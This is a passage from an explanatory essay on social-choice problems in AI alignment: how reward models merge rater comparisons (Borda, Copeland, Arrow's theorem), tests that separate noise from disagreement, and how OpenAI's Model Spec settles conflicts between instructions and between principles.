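The AI rater's verdict also combines many judgments. The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict, which was right 87.7% of the time. They used the share of runs that agreed with this verdict as the model's confidence. The AI's verdict stood if confidence was above 0.62, and otherwise the human majority decided.

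This rule gave people the final say on 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. On those, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, though the researchers chose the threshold from those that worked best on the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new data. Giving people search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy further, to 91.3%. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much.

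Each final label therefore depends on several people or up to 50 runs of a model, and on a threshold that the researchers set. Arrow's theorem poses no problem here while the question is factual, because the ratings are evidence about one correct answer, as in the jury theorem. Even so, the researchers took the correct answers from another group of human raters, whom they considered more reliable. If the question were which of two accurate answers is better, the same threshold would determine whose values count.

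### How a reward model merges comparisons

When raters compare answers by preference, developers usually pool the comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Fitting the model reconciles raters who disagree, although Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) write in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that this approach largely sidesteps the question of how to do so. In the ideal case described earlier, the fitted model ranks answers by their Borda scores, and Halpern and colleagues present a short proof of this.

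Let p(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer answer y to answer z, and let r(y) be the reward for y. The standard model, called Bradley–Terry, predicts that y beats z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Training chooses the rewards that minimise

L = −E[p(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))],

where E is the average over answers y and z drawn at random from the same set. An answer paired with itself counts as half a win.

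1. At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each reward r(y) is zero. This gives E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = E_z[p(y, z)], where E_z is the average over z.
2. The right-hand side is the Borda score of y, meaning its average win rate. The fitted model therefore predicts every answer's average win rate correctly, even if it is wrong about particular pairs.
3. Let f(t) = E_z[σ(t − r(z))]. This function is the same for every answer and increases with t. Since the Borda score of y equals f(r(y)), an answer with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward.

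Suppose three raters rank three answers ABC and two rank them BCA. With two points for first place, one for second and none for last, B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2. B wins, although three of the five raters prefer A to B. Solving the equations in step 1 shows how the reward model arrives at this result:

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
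| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions for each answer have the right average. For example, A's are 42% and 78%, which average 60%. But the model predicts the wrong winner between A and B.

If the developer removes C, A wins by three votes to two, although no rater has changed their mind. C's presence decides whether A or B comes first, even though every rater thinks C is worse than B. Arrow's theorem leads us to expect this violation of independence from a rule with no dictator.

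B is a defensible choice because nobody ranks it last, while two raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda scores favour widely acceptable answers over those a narrow majority prefers. Critics object that this rewards bland answers.

Many developers replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. In the example, A then beats both B and C, while B beats only C. The Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many of these contests they win, puts A first. The same five raters' opinions would therefore train a model towards B under one procedure and towards A under the other. The Copeland rule also violates independence, as does the ranking by wins that Yu and colleagues used to filter training data.

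Later training can turn a narrow lead into a large one. In the ideal case, the trained model gives answer y with a probability proportional to

π₀(y) e^(βr(y)),

where π₀(y) is its probability before this training and β controls how strongly the model pursues reward. Suppose the model at first gives A, B and C equally often. With the rewards from the example, it gives B 51% of the time if β is 1 and 82% of the time if β is 5. A lead of 7 points to 6 has become a near-monopoly for an answer that most raters like less than A.

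### When a reward model overrules everyone

Real reward models compute scores from features of the answers rather than storing a separate score for each one, so changing the score of one answer also changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that such a model can score one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second, which violates the weak Pareto condition.

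The proof uses rewards that are weighted sums of two features. Two of the answers are almost identical, and every rater slightly prefers the one with less of the first feature and more of the second. But comparisons between other answers, which differ far more, lead the model to give the first feature a large positive weight. The best overall fit therefore contradicts the raters' unanimous preference on the near-identical pair, because matching it would do little to reduce the total error.

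The features also determine which disagreements a reward model can represent. If two answers have the same features, the model must give them the same score, which hides any preference cycle that includes both. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* splits the model's error into a part caused by missing distinctions and a part caused by preferences that no single score can fit. More detailed features reduce the first part but can increase the second. In tests on three sets of real preferences, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A developer who chooses the features therefore also chooses which conflicts between raters have to be settled in training.

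### Noise or disagreement

Defenders of pooling can reply that raters are all estimating the same standard, such as the developer's guidelines, with some error, rather than voting. Combining their ratings would cancel out the errors and reveal that standard. There would then be only one ranking, and Arrow's theorem would not apply. The Bradley–Terry model builds in this assumption, because it gives each answer one true reward and attributes every departure from it to chance.

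The reply works well for factual questions and for raters who stand in for the designers, a role Coyne calls extension. Ge and colleagues argue that it fails for alignment more generally, where people can legitimately disagree because their values differ.

Data can help decide between the two views, but only if each rater makes more than one comparison. Suppose each rater compares A and B once, and half choose A and half choose B. The totals could be the same whether everyone is indifferent and picks at random or half the raters strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough to tell such populations apart, under mild assumptions about how preferences are structured.

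A simple version of the test asks each rater to choose between A and B twice. Suppose raters contradict themselves 18% of the time, as they would if each answer had an independent 10% chance of being a slip. If all raters shared one standard, two different raters would also disagree 18% of the time, and about 90% of all answers would favour the same option. But if only 58% of answers favour A, two different raters disagree 49% of the time, far more than the 18% expected from slips alone. Correcting for slips gives (0.58 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.6, so about 60% of raters really prefer A and 40% prefer B.

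In this test, a slip can look like a firm opinion if raters remember their first answer and repeat it. A rater who always misreads the guidelines also looks the same as one with different values. Giving raters clearer instructions or facts they lack would help separate these cases, because it should reduce disagreement caused by confusion but not disagreement caused by different values.

Pooled comparisons allow another check. For any pair, the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who prefer the first answer. If one set of rewards plus random noise explains the data, the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, because the differences in reward cancel out. In Condorcet's example, each share is two thirds, so the total is 3 log 2, or about 2.1, which a single standard with this kind of noise cannot produce.

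A single judge with cyclic preferences could produce a total far from zero, so such a total does not show that raters disagree with each other. Raters can also disagree and still produce a total of zero. This happens if half of them rank the answers ABC and the other half CBA, because every pair then splits evenly.

Correcting for human error requires a model of the "true" values behind people's answers, and Conitzer and colleagues question whether such values correspond to anything real. They also worry that developers could use these corrections to discard inconvenient feedback. In the example above, a developer who treats all disagreement as noise would train the model towards A and count the views of 40% of the raters as mistakes.

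### The case for choosing the rule openly

If developers cannot avoid an aggregation rule, they can at least choose it on purpose. Conitzer and colleagues make this their main proposal and describe pooled training as an opaque or flawed way to combine preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* similarly points out that training methods can amount to the Borda count even when their designers mean to stay neutral.

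An example from the position paper shows how much the choice can matter. Twenty-three voters rank three options:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | ABC |
| 4 | ACB |
| 9 | BCA |
| 4 | CAB |
| 2 | CBA |

Under the Borda count, C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The majorities form a cycle, and the ranked pairs method drops the narrowest one, A's win over B, which leaves the ranking BCA and makes B the winner. More data about the voters would not show which of the three results is right, because all three methods already use the same preferences.

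According to the position paper, choosing a rule deliberately should take more people's interests into account, give more accurate answers to factual questions and make people more willing to accept the resulting system. In one version of the proposal, several raters rank the same set of answers, and the developer merges their rankings using an openly chosen rule before training the reward model on them. In another, a model learns to predict how different kinds of people would score an answer, and the developer combines the predicted scores for a sample of people representing everyone the system affects.

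The rule for combining scores also affects whether raters have a reason to be honest. Suppose two raters score an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If the developer takes the average, the third rater can report 0 instead of 3 and lower the result from 5 to 4, which is closer to their own view. If the developer takes the median, the result is 6 whether they report 3 or 0, so they gain nothing by exaggerating.

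Arrow's theorem still applies when the aggregation rule is public. Conitzer and colleagues accept that avoiding dictators and vetoes means weakening independence. But outsiders can see which condition the developer gave up, and can object. Using five raters per question instead of one requires five times as many judgments. Someone must also choose the rule, and that person or committee may have more influence than any individual rater.

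Wojtowicz and colleagues similarly point out that proposals to record each person's preferences separately leave open how to combine them. One rule they study, random dictatorship, brings back the single overseer by picking one participant at random and following that person's preferences. Under their assumptions, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, and a preference that everyone shares always prevails.

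If the draw happens only once, the one-voter proof applies. A new draw for each comparison would bring back the cycles that arise when a judge's ranking keeps changing.

### Written standards as the overseer

Developers can also replace raters with a document. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a language model uses them to judge answers. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Several people may have written such a document, and its principles may conflict, even though it looks like a single overseer because everyone can consult the same text.

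According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of people have contributed text to the Spec, and anyone at the company can propose changes. Staff from research, product, safety, policy, legal and other teams give input, and a broad group approves the final version. OpenAI wants many contributors because nobody can keep the full set of behaviours and their consequences in mind.

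The document is therefore the work of a group. OpenAI adds that real consensus is often possible once people write down the trade-offs precisely. There is no aggregation problem when everyone agrees on a ranking, but otherwise the text reflects whatever compromise the approvers accepted, and compromises on different questions may be inconsistent with each other.

### Conflicts between instructions

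OpenAI's Model Spec resolves conflicting instructions with a chain of command, which gives each instruction a level of authority. OpenAI's hard rules outrank instructions from developers, who build products on its models, and developers' instructions outrank those of users. The model must therefore refuse to help a user make a bomb, because a hard rule forbids it. It can generally make fun of a user who asks it to, because the default against abuse has less authority than the user's request.

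In Arrow's terms, this resembles the judge who puts accuracy first and uses other criteria only to break ties. Suppose the hard rules divide answers into allowed and forbidden, the developer ranks the allowed ones, and the user breaks the developer's ties. If each source is consistent, the result is a ranking with a dictator, here OpenAI. This comparison is a reconstruction, but it fits the blogger thezvi's observation in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the Spec is the only source of instructions with the highest authority.

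A dictator in this sense may leave others plenty of freedom. OpenAI sets few hard rules, most of them prohibitions, so developers and users make most of the choices. Under the chain of command, a model can have several human overseers at once, even in a conversation with one person.

### Conflicts between principles

A chain of command helps less when two principles have the same authority. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation. This does not fully rank the five, and thezvi notes that they often conflict.

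Faithfulness alone can leave conflicts unresolved. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that a faithful model should work out what OpenAI, developers and users want and value rather than obey literally, and use judgment when its understanding is incomplete. Suppose a user asks the model to send an angry email that they may later regret. Sending it serves what the user wants now, while holding back may serve what they would want on reflection. Under the Spec, the model can raise the concern but should not treat its guess about the user's later view as the user's decision.

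That example settles one kind of conflict. For others, the Spec lists considerations to balance. When a model acts on someone's behalf, for instance, it should avoid irreversible steps and unpleasant surprises, but also finish the task quickly and well. The list does not specify how much speed to give up for caution. OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution, which also needs something like case law to settle unforeseen situations. Worked examples can serve as case law, but thezvi complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and so do not teach the model what to do in hard cases.

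OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't explicitly address. In those situations, a model applying the Spec has to weigh its principles. If the model also labels training data, it is in the same position as a single judge with several criteria. Experiments on language-model judges give reason to doubt that such a judge will weigh its criteria consistently.

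Early constitutional AI settled conflicts between principles less deliberately. As Conitzer and colleagues describe the method, a model repeatedly drew one principle and revised its answer to fit it, so if two principles conflicted, the one drawn later prevailed. At a later stage, a model was given several principles together with two answers, and its probability of choosing each answer became training data, so the model itself settled the conflict. The position paper suggests treating principles as voters instead. A system would learn to rate answers by each principle separately and then combine the ratings. This would make the weighing visible, but it would also expose the system to Okasha's version of Arrow's theorem if the ratings supply only rankings.

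### Public input and revisions

Companies can ask the public what a written standard should contain. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) states that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and changed the text in response to some of the disagreements. The survey gives the Spec a better claim to legitimacy than its staff authors could give it alone. It also reintroduces a pool of raters at an earlier stage, when the standard is written, and OpenAI decides which disagreements lead to changes. Halpern and colleagues likewise describe a constitution as the product of preference aggregation.

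Revisions also make it harder to treat the document as one overseer. According to Infobae, OpenAI published one version of the Spec on August 18, 2026 and the next on October 29. The later version lets users override the principle on controlling side effects, which thezvi says previously had the highest level of authority. A model that labels answers under both versions could therefore give opposite verdicts on the same pair, even if each version is consistent. Training on both sets of labels would combine two rankings, as with the judge who changed their mind between Monday and Tuesday. A developer could avoid this by relabelling the older comparisons under the new version.
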